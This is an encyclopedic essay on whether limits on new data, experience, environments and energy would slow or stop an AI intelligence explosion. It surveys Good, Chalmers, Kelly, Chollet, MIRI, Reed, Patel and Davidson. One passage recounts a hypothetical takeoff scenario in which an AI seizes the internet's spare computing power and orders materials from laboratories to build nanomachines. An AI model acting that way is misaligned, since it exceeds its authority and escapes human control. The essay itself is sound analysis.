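# Limits on the growth of intelligence from new experience, physical environments and energy

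## The question and its basic terms

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a system needs data to learn from, computer chips, and electricity to run them. If it learns by doing, it also needs an environment to act in. Researchers disagree about whether the supply of these resources limits how far and how fast an intelligent system's knowledge and ability can grow, or whether a system that directs its own learning could produce far more of those resources than people have so far.

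The supply of new experience varies enormously from one subject to another. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, played about 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), and by then it could beat the best chess program of the day. Nobody can test a drug against ageing at that pace, because the people who take it have to grow old first. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says an answer could take 60 years. A more intelligent designer might choose a better drug to test, but would not make the volunteers age faster. Most of the activities in dispute, such as writing software, running a company, operating a factory and designing the next AI system, lie somewhere between chess and ageing.

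### Learning from experience

Experience here means data that a system obtains by acting and observing the result, as opposed to records that others made. For example, the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch by playing itself. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it discovered both beginners' and advanced joseki, the standard corner openings that human players learn, and came to prefer better variations as training went on. A student who learns the same openings from a manual is using records.

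An environment is whatever a system acts in and gets feedback from, such as a game, a sealed-off copy of a software project, a laboratory or a market. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Transformer gives the example of a Pokémon video game where an AI model captures creatures, fights battles and trades, and earns points based on the outcome. A model can play a game like that an enormous number of times because the game runs as fast as the computer allows, while events in a hospital ward can't be sped up this way.

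Transfer means using in one setting what a system learned in another. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, points out in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) that people easily confuse the transfer of skills with the transfer of learning algorithms. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, so its skill does not transfer, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game by training on it.

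Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, which Transformer compares with the far larger amount that the robotaxi company Waymo needed to train its cars. Researchers usually state such gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Davidson estimates that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from roughly five to six orders of magnitude more tokens (words or pieces of words) than a human ever processes, or 100,000 to a million times as many.

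One way to meet the need for training data is to generate it. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model or program rather than recorded from people or the world. For example, a model can write many mathematics problems with answers, discard the ones that fail a check, and leave the rest for its successor to train on. The procedure that checks the answers is called a verifier. This method works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

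Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computation, a company using it doubles its effective compute without adding any chips.

### Three ways data can fall short

"More data" can mean greater quantity, higher quality or wider coverage, a breakdown Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley. Greater quantity means more of the same, such as more text like Wikipedia's or more coding exercises no harder than those a model already has. Data falls short in quality when it shows the right skill at too low a level. It can be improved by adding expert demonstrations, such as step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems, by adding harder exercises, or by removing bad examples. Coverage is lacking when the data contains no instance of a skill, and Davidson gives the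 example of operating the machines in a factory. His subtler example is a collection of data that is full of finished financial spreadsheets but never shows an analyst building one.

A method that relieves one kind of data shortage may not relieve another. Chess self-play supplies unlimited games, and the games get better as the player does, so it addresses both quantity and quality, but it provides no data for learning to run a lathe. Better sample efficiency most directly eases a shortage of quantity. It also makes thin coverage easier to repair, but a learner that needs ten examples instead of ten million still has to get those ten. A claim that AI is "running out of data", or that synthetic data has solved the problem, therefore means little unless the speaker names the kind of data and the skill.

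### The intelligence explosion

These shortages would matter to any technology that learns, but they matter more to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which depends on a self-reinforcing process. The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) proposed this idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow.

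Six years later, Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

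Good expected the machine to improve through more than thought alone. It would learn from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, under an instructor who would treat it much like a child. It would also improve itself by "acquiring new equipment". Good worried about the cost of the first machine, but in arguing from one machine to the next, he took the lessons and the equipment for granted and did not show that either would keep pace with the designer.

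The philosopher David Chalmers later made the reasoning exact in *The Singularity* (2010). He considers some capacity *G*, such as programming ability, and supposes that any increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. If people can build a system whose *G* is δ times their own, where δ is greater than one, that system can build another with at least δ times its own *G*, and after *n* generations *G* has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If each generation gains 10 per cent (δ = 1.1), *G* grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

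The argument assumes proportionate increase, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis and considers the most crucial assumption. He adds that the capacity must be used, which a lack of resources might prevent. He observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something, such as energy. But he thinks it likely that foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of machines.

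Current debate is mostly about a narrower possibility, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Davidson dates its start to the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. From then on, the company can add researchers by running more copies of a program. Other inputs are harder to increase, and a shortage of them could hold the process back. The best-known worry is about computation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that progress requires "compute-heavy experiments" and past some point might not speed up any further without more chips. A shortage of data could also limit progress.

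In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) explains the arithmetic of bottlenecks, drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For example, suppose a research project takes a year, with nine tenths of that time spent thinking and programming and one tenth spent waiting for results. Researchers who thought infinitely fast would still need more than five weeks.

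It is hard to say how much of AI research consists of such waiting. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, think the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and recommend experiments as the best way to improve on them.

### Stopping growth and slowing it

People who say that data or energy "limits" AI may mean that it stops growth, slows growth once, or slows growth more at every step. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as though it supported another.

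Growth in intelligence can stop because it reaches an upper limit. Chalmers grants that physics may set such a limit, but sees little reason to think that humans are close to it. Growth can also dwindle when no limit is near, because each gain is smaller than the last. He gives the example of a 10 per cent improvement that leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each generation is still better than the one before, but if the gains keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 22 per cent.

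A one-time slowdown lengthens every step by the same proportion. Davidson supposes that, with no obstacle, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If an obstacle makes everything take 50% longer, the steps take six months and a month and a half. Progress arrives later but still accelerates. The obstacle he has in mind is the lack of human experts to copy. Once AI is better than the best of them, it has to construct superior examples for itself, which is harder. But experts provide no more help at one later step than at another, so he thinks losing them lengthens each step without stopping the acceleration.

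Thorstad describes research as a process that gets harder as it goes, like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

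However, a growing slowdown cancels acceleration only if the difficulty rises faster than the researchers improve. The first two rows below are from Davidson's example, and the rest are hypothetical figures that extend it to the other cases for comparison.

| Obstacle | Human level to somewhat above | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month |
| One-time slowdown | 6 months | 1.5 months |
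| Growing slowdown, mild | 6 months | 3 months |
| Growing slowdown, severe | 6 months | 9 months |
| Stop | 6 months | never |

After the first step, every row with an obstacle looks the same. An observer who saw only that AI had taken six months instead of four could not tell whether the obstacle was temporary or the start of a limit on growth. The past record is also hard to interpret, because a growing slowdown can stay hidden for decades if inputs grow fast enough to offset it. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, by figures that Thorstad cites, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule because the industry put in vastly more labour and capital. AI researchers could plausibly supply the labour, but opinions divide on whether the experience, the places to act and the energy could grow alongside it.

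Some hold that most valuable capabilities exist only in practice, in workplaces, laboratories and markets, so an AI system has to learn them there at the pace those places allow. Others, including Davidson, expect AI to invent a learning method so efficient that a modest amount of new real-world data would be enough. A third group thinks AI systems could generate their own experience by creating problems and opponents for themselves that get harder as they improve. Others take the more philosophical view that knowledge has no upper bound and that further knowledge can solve any particular shortage. Still others think the limit is the supply of electricity and computing hardware, which takes time to expand however good the software becomes.

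## The view that capability has to be learned from the real world

Some arguments for this view are about discovering facts that nobody yet knows. Others are about skills that people have but that a machine has had no chance to practise. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known argument about discovery in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that a clever enough mind can solve problems just by thinking about them.

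Kelly was responding to a scenario then popular among people who expected a sudden takeoff. In it, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding a few hours later, and emails rush orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later, a courier delivers the ingredients for a nanomachine. Kelly thought this story confused intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading every paper and thinking about it, because the papers do not contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time because they depend on the slow metabolism of cells.

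In a longer essay, Kelly (2017) responds to the objection that a machine could simulate the cell. He argues that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body, and someone would still have to check any simpler model against real bodies in real time. He is right about complete simulations, but this doesn't establish his conclusion, because a model can omit details and still predict accurately. An astronomer can predict where Jupiter will be in a century without modelling its weather, because the weather hardly affects the orbit. For ageing, nobody yet knows which details a model can safely omit, and finding out takes experiments.

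Kelly applies the same reasoning to AI research, which he thinks needs trial and error as well as thought. He still expects AI to speed up science considerably, and he admits he could be wrong about the rest. His argument against thinkism implies a limit on how fast discoveries can be made, but not on how much can eventually be discovered.

### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He held that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, upbringing, culture and tools, and he objected to picturing it as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve by itself. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a language of fewer than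 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Improving the brain alone, he wrote, is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods to come out. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet grants that systems can improve themselves, but says that improving one part usually turns another into the bottleneck.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI agrees that a mind needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but denies that the amount has to be large or that collecting it has to take decades instead of days.

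MIRI illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from observation, gives the chance of heads on the next toss after *M* heads and *N* tails as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

The rule puts the chance of heads at one half before any toss and at five sixths after four heads in a row. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule's estimate will probably reach about three quarters within a dozen tosses and about 73 per cent after a couple of hundred. Someone who already knew the bias would gain very little over the rule. The rule would do just as well with a coin that landed heads 7 per cent of the time, so it needs experience, but not much. A person learns more from the same tosses because they also notice patterns that the rule misses, such as strict alternation between heads and tails.

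MIRI also uses the coin to answer another of Chollet's points. Chollet had argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance across all possible problems. MIRI replies that the real world contains only orderly problems, in which the past is some guide to the future, and that some learners handle far more of those than others.

Its main evidence is that AlphaGo Zero needed only three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go. MIRI saw no reason why a more general system could not overtake human scientific reasoning in a similar way, and remarked that nobody had yet explained what made Go different. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay discussed below, answers that self-play gave AlphaGo Zero virtually unlimited data, because people designed Go so that a computer can simulate it completely. No computer can do this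 for a hospital, so each trial there is slower and more expensive, but how many trials a good learner would need remains an open question.

MIRI also guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, with access to computers but without new experiments in physics or biology, AI progress might go 50 times faster. On that guess, the bottlenecks would remove 95 per cent of the speed-up but still leave a very large one.

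### Inherited knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) traces the history behind Chollet's point about culture. It argues that people succeed through cumulative culture, in which each generation copies what earlier ones worked out and adds a little, until the culture holds far more than anyone could invent in a lifetime. *Limits to Learning* applies this idea to AI. Its examples include Arctic explorers who starved in places where the Inuit lived, because they did not know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothing. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years without inventing the far more convenient Hindu-Arabic system, which reached them in translations from Arabic.

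MIRI treats the Moon landings as a sign of general intelligence, since humans can work on the Moon and octopuses cannot. *Limits to Learning* instead treats them as evidence of how much practice an unfamiliar task demands. The astronauts trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, and some died doing so, while the engineers had the budget to keep failing at rockets until they knew enough to succeed. The essay also offers a choice between immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years and an immediate IQ of 200, and anyone who would choose the papers already partly accepts its argument.

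MIRI asks every sceptic why an argument against superhuman AI would not equally prove that humans cannot outdo chimpanzees. The essay also has an answer to this, which is that humans outdo chimpanzees by copying, and that the difference in individual intelligence is "small to none". The claim about individual intelligence goes too far, because the essay itself says that humans have an inborn drive to imitate and brains that evolved to absorb culture quickly, and those are differences between individual human and chimpanzee brains. A machine might be better than people at absorbing culture by as wide a margin as people are better than chimpanzees.

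Language models also start with much of the inherited knowledge, because they train on so much of what people have written. They lack what people pass on only by showing, and what nobody has discovered yet. Many copies of an AI that pooled their results would form their own culture, which might accumulate knowledge quickly. Cumulative culture is therefore good evidence that new knowledge takes many trials, but weaker evidence that the trials have to happen at a human pace.

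### Reed's argument

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, has made the fullest argument about skill. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the expectation that an AI able to automate AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else without experience outside the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed predicts that an isolated AI would continue to raise its scores on its own tests, but its ability outside the laboratory would not keep up.

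Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they have had a chance to practise, rather than building up a general intelligence that carries over to everything. This is why, on Reed's account, a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly says that researchers "solve domains when we focus on them, not really by accident", although some generalisation does occur. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and grading criteria. He found job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files.

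Patel also infers that data drives most of the progress, because models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy training data by questioning a model through its public interface, but they cannot copy its design that way. These arguments concern today's training methods, however, and Reed acknowledges that he may be underrating how well reinforcement learning generalises.

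Reed's next premise is that for most skills, the data a model would need for practice does not exist. He treats programming as an exception because the code that programmers have posted online is the work itself, so a model that correctly predicts the next line of a good program has written that line. A book about a negotiation only describes the work, so a model that predicts its sentences perfectly has learned to write about negotiating. Similarly, a chess program trained on commentary instead of games would learn to write commentary. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to the website where programmers share code and to a start-up's second big round of investment.

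He suggests imagining how coding models would have developed if the internet had never existed. He guesses that companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for its absence, and he thinks most tasks are in that position now.

The contrast is sound but a matter of degree. Negotiators' emails and marked-up draft contracts are part of the negotiation itself, although they are mostly private and omit the phone calls. Published code usually leaves out abandoned attempts and arguments over design. Reed counts some legal, marketing and communications work as partly on the side of code. A knife fight, another of his examples, is at the opposite extreme from code.

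Reed adds that better sample efficiency is no help "if the sum of relevant data is 0". But few skills have no data at all, and a description is of some use to a reader who understands it. An AI company can also collect data. Reed would answer that collecting it is the contact with the world he means. He would add that researchers confined to a data centre could not tell which of two learning methods was better without real and varied problems to try them on.

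The remaining option is simulation, but Reed doubts that an AI could grade its own practice at something it does not yet understand. In SWE-bench, a test in which AI models repair real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept, even though software is one of the easiest kinds of work to check. An AI that practised winning elections could grade itself only against its own idea of an election.

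### What only a market reveals

Reed calls his deeper objection to simulation Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. He says he is not sure he fully understands the point, and notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first. Hayek argued that no central planner can run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If scattering were the only difficulty, a powerful AI might overcome it by collecting more information.

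Reed's version of this view is harder to rebut. A new product's buyers have not yet decided what they would give up to have it, and many could not say if asked. They reveal their preferences when they choose, so before the product is on sale there is no data for an AI to copy into a simulation, however intelligent it is.

How far the Hayekian point applies depends on what the AI is trying to find out. Reed thinks an isolated data centre would not manage to cure Alzheimer's disease, design killer drones the size of a mosquito or run a Fortune 500 company. The point fits the company well, since customers, employees and competitors all respond to what it does. It does not fit Alzheimer's, because whether a molecule slows the disease is a fact about brains that a trial does not change. Researchers may need the trial because their models of the brain are poor, but that is Kelly's argument, and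 better models would weaken it.

Engineering problems also differ in how well they can be simulated. Physics determines whether a drone will fly, and engineers can simulate much of that. Whether the drone would help Ukraine depends on how Russian forces respond once they have seen it, which makes the problem more like predicting a market. A simulation for learning this kind of skill has to include other people's decisions, and it will be wrong wherever it predicts them incorrectly.

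Even in business the point has limits. Companies hold long records of customers' past choices, and a simulated market only has to be good enough to practise on. Reed compares an AI leaving the data centre to his playing *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and within five minutes of play the plan is worthless. But the game has fixed rules, and a computer could play it against itself. Reed failed to predict a particular group of opponents, which is a problem any newcomer to a market has. Human entrepreneurs get by with a few attempts and a lot of adjustment. So the Hayekian step shows that an AI could not know in advance how the market would respond, but not that it would need more attempts than a person.

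### Learning on the job

Patel agrees that skill comes from experience, but he puts more of the blame on the learner. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student would learn like this, and he thinks users of language models have to teach them in much the same way, because when a session ends, the model forgets what it learned. Models lack continual learning, the ability to improve through work as an employee does.

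Patel (2025) describes a small example from a dinner in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist said that part of her work was judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that it would not be worthwhile to train one model for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for her next small task. Most jobs consist of many such tasks.

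If AI learned on the job, contact with the world would speed up its growth instead of slowing it. Copies of one system could work in thousands of occupations and merge what they learned, and Patel thinks the combined system might quickly become superintelligent with no further improvement in its algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a human does.

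Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. Calendar time also limits this plan. A million copies can gather a million days of experience in one day, but none can learn in that day how a five-year investment turns out.

Herbie Bradley's version of the view comes largely from social media posts, which Reed draws on. Bradley warns against treating an AI company as "a black box separate from the world" in which a system could improve with no outside help. Reed also credits him with suggesting that once AI handles the routine part of a job, the remaining tasks are different, and data collected earlier no longer covers them. If he is right, one large round of data collection would not be enough, because each advance would create a need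 for more.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

Reed disputes the expected route to superintelligence and its timetable, without claiming that it is impossible. He thinks the world will "almost certainly" not look normal in 50 years. In his account, AI companies need not wait for customers, because they could build their own factories and hire workers to wear cameras. He counts this as contact with the world because it is slow and expensive. If he is right, the owners of industrial data have more bargaining power than they realise, and policymakers worry too much about what AI companies do in private. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree much more about when the necessary advances will come than about whether they will, with sceptics expecting them to take perhaps five years, 20 years or longer.

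Davidson, at Forethought, opposes this view but accepts that today's trained models generalise poorly, that an AI developed in a data centre would at first lack data on most real jobs, and that it would have to get that data from the world. He doesn't think this would take long, because he expects the AI to have invented a far more efficient way of learning by then. He guesses it would take about a year in competitive industries.

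Reed's premises about practice and missing data show that some contact with the world is necessary, which is hard to deny for most skills. They do not establish how much is needed, and his conclusion depends on the amount. His case for a large amount rests mostly on a judgement about practical delays. He told Transformer that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, wore a camera and narrated the job, months of recordings would only be a beginning. The first attempt to train on them would fail, he said, and such delays would add up to several years. That is plausible to anyone who has worked on a large project, but neither his estimate nor Davidson's figure of one year is a measurement.

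Much also depends on whether AI research is more like code or more like negotiation, the two kinds of work Reed contrasts. If it is like code, an isolated AI could become superhuman at it, build a better learner, and only then go out to collect data. Reed's essay seems to allow for this, since it treats coding as the great exception, but he argues against it in his interview with Transformer. He says there that AI research is a bundle of skills, including judging which experiments are worth running, operating computing clusters the size of small cities and making the chips, and that people learned each of them through long experience. He suspects that an automated researcher would be especially bad at inventing a new paradigm. Davidson replies that AI companies do AI research every day, so it is the occupation in which they are least short of real practice.

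## The view that a better learner needs little new data

Reed's conclusion depends on how much contact with the world a learner needs. People who expect only a short delay point out that humans need very little. They argue that if a brain can learn a language or a trade from so little data, a machine could too, once somebody works out how.

### Children and learner drivers

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a report on a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Meta's Llama 3 model was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. The contest's earlier report, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), puts the typical gap lower, at 1,000 to 10,000 times, which would fit models trained on hundreds of billions of words.

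Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compares this with the millions or billions of labelled examples, and millions of simulated trials, used to train the best driverless systems of the time. His estimate is optimistic, since the insurance broker Howden (2025) cites the British driving agency's average of 67 hours before the test, or about 2,000 miles at 30 miles an hour. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver, which the company equates to over 300 human lifetimes of driving (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions more miles in simulation, partly to practise events too rare to meet on the road.

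These totals overstate what the learning required, because the cars could already drive themselves when they covered those 270 million miles. Waymo also has to show that its cars are safe, which takes far more driving than learning to drive does. According to Transformer, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think driverless cars took decades because safety and practical concerns limited the speed of each round of learning.

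A more basic objection is that the teenager, by 17, has already spent years learning how objects move and what other people tend to do, with a brain that evolution had suited to learning such things. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on this kind of knowledge by disguising a simple platform game, for example by drawing its meaningful objects as plain blocks. When they hid the main cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Removing most of the same cues from a smaller game barely affected a program that learned by trial and error, because it had never relied on them.

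So the fair comparison is between a person and a machine that has also had a general education. Language models get one from most of what people have written, yet Patel estimates that each further skill still takes hundreds of human experts to teach, whereas a programmer can learn a new programming language from a book. Evolution can't have passed down detailed knowledge on that scale either. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and 15 trillion tokens of text take up tens of thousands of times as much space. Evolution seems instead to have supplied a good way of learning and some starting assumptions. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to write it as a program, although evolution needed an immense number of lives to find it.

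Children also take in sights, sounds and touch, which might make up for the missing words. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that this accounts for the gap, since deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Choosing what to look at could in theory explain the whole gap, but Gwern finds that what children choose to explore is not especially informative.

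The BabyLM contest shows that researchers can close part of the gap for language. Entrants trained models on at most 100 million words, and the first round's winners beat models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar, language tasks and generalisation. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 124 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, trained on 100 million tokens of data that had been changed slightly to target particular constructions. On one test of pronouns such as "herself", it scored 78.9 per cent, while a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 49.6 per cent. The small model learned from well-chosen examples, so its score reflects the coverage of its data as much as its ability to learn. It would also be of little use for other tasks, such as writing software.

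### How much a few observations can reveal

Humans may be far from the limit of efficient learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second. Each change carries one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, which take about a month and a half to arrive.

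Researchers notice that the sequence nearly repeats every 16,384 bits and conclude that it encodes a grid, like a picture. After ten years of work, they have two main theories of what the grid shows. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour one theory over the other. The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens who run the humans' universe as a simulation, where time passes much faster than in the aliens' own world. The humans go on to infer enough about the aliens' physics to build machines in that world. From the first real conversation to the end, the aliens experience three days and the humans half a billion years.

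Yudkowsky argues that even the best scientists waste most of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The number of forms that data can take limits such feats. A sequence of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ forms, and seeing one of them cannot distinguish between hypotheses that both predicted it, so *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ hypotheses. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024, and picking one out of a million takes at least 20. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and gives a version of it, that one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. But he points out that a limit can be very high. The number of hypotheses that four million bits could in principle distinguish has more than a million digits.

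A photograph therefore contains enough bits to identify a short set of equations, provided the bits bear on those equations. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that the bits in the apple footage do not. After 20 frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. The frames would look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force. Two apples side by side attract each other, but the pull is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze, and no webcam could detect it. To prefer Newton's theory, the observer would have to assume an enormous unseen mass outside the picture, when simpler explanations fit just as well.

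Titotal reveals near the end of the post that its pictures of an apple and of grass came from computer graphics software whose code included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. An observer who deduced either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

This dispute is partly about wording. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think the correct theory likely, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be considering that theory. A mind that can list every simple theory will have the true one on its list, but the list is of little use until an observation rules some theories out. So titotal's objection holds for anything an AI would rely on.

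*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, objects that extracting an answer takes work even when the data contain it. Its example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains everything needed to solve it, but 20 cities allow about 61 quadrillion round trips, and a few hundred allow more than any computer could check by brute force. The essay concedes that discovering a law of physics is a different kind of problem. Better methods than brute force have also found the exact shortest route through tens of thousands of cities, and believers in a better learner hope for this sort of gain.

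Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans need little data only because they spend ten years of a whole civilisation's effort thinking about each grid. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* adds that intelligent systems avoid repeating this effort by storing patterns and reusing them, so a learner that knows nothing has to be slow. It concludes that training an AI will always take a lot of data and time at the start. But an AI company would start with a model that already knew most of what people have published, and Davidson's argument is about how such a model would progress from there.

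### Three phases of progress

In the analysis Forethought published in September 2026, Davidson divides the future into three phases and examines whether data would run short in each. In the first, AI companies keep scaling up their systems until AI matches humans at AI research. The second is the software intelligence explosion, which happens inside data centres. In the third, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of specific jobs from data about those jobs.

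He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the first phase. Shortages of high-quality text already reduce the gains from training on more text, and little data shows good research taste, which is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to carry over poorly to new tasks, companies might have to build practice problems for nearly every part of AI research, or record their researchers' screens.

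Davidson expects fewer problems in the second phase, because a company that sees its AI fail at a research task can build training data to fix the weakness. He also doesn't think the explosion needs a growing quantity of data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset across many experiments. He concedes that some new methods work better the more computation and data a company trains with. If holding training computation constant halved the speed of progress, the acceleration could well stop, but he classes this as a shortage of computation. His forecast also depends on how much of past software progress came from better data.

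He finds two obstacles that would slow the second phase. He calls the first the paradigm tax. A model today can work well with the transformer, the design behind most language models, because it was trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, there will be no tutorials for it yet. The AI's successor won't learn to use the new design well from a handful of the AI's own papers, because it will still need far more examples than a person does. An AI that matched human researchers on the old technique could therefore do worse than they do on the one it had just invented. It could write many varied examples, but that takes computation. It could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones.

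The AI is at a disadvantage as long as it needs more examples than a person to learn a new idea. Davidson thinks better training methods, better synthetic data and longer working memory could all help it learn from as few examples as a person does.

The second obstacle is what he calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that a company can easily get from human experts or from things they have built. Companies have been moving towards this ceiling. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. An AI that is already better than the bankers has to think at length to produce a better example, or set problems whose solutions would surpass existing work. Both are harder than hiring an expert but still possible, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

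Davidson notes some evidence that the second obstacle is small. In many fields, training data is already close to the ceiling, and if progress in those fields has not slowed, crossing the ceiling may not matter much. He would be surprised if the two obstacles together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

One reader of the newsletter version published by Forethought doubted that the explosion could start before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. The reader argued that judgement about what to try next has to keep up with the research, and that a researcher can only keep it current by learning from a few recent results. Davidson had in effect already replied in a footnote, which says that human researchers will do the parts of research with little data while AI is weak at them. Without human help, according to the footnote, an AI would get by through constant checking and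 very long thinking. This would be very inefficient, but the AI's speed and numbers could make up for it. The disagreement matters because the whole plan relies on AI inventing a more efficient way to learn while it is still an inefficient learner.

### Recording people at work

By the third phase, Davidson expects AI to learn from real-world data at least as efficiently as humans do. He says this could come from better training from scratch, better learning from what is in the model's working memory, practice on synthetic data, or a new approach. He is unsure about the first, because nobody has clear figures on how much training efficiency has improved. He also assumes that a method invented on digital tasks would work on physical ones.

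The data would then come from recordings. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, the AI would have 4,000 months, or about 300 years, of recordings. For a job that only one person does, the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

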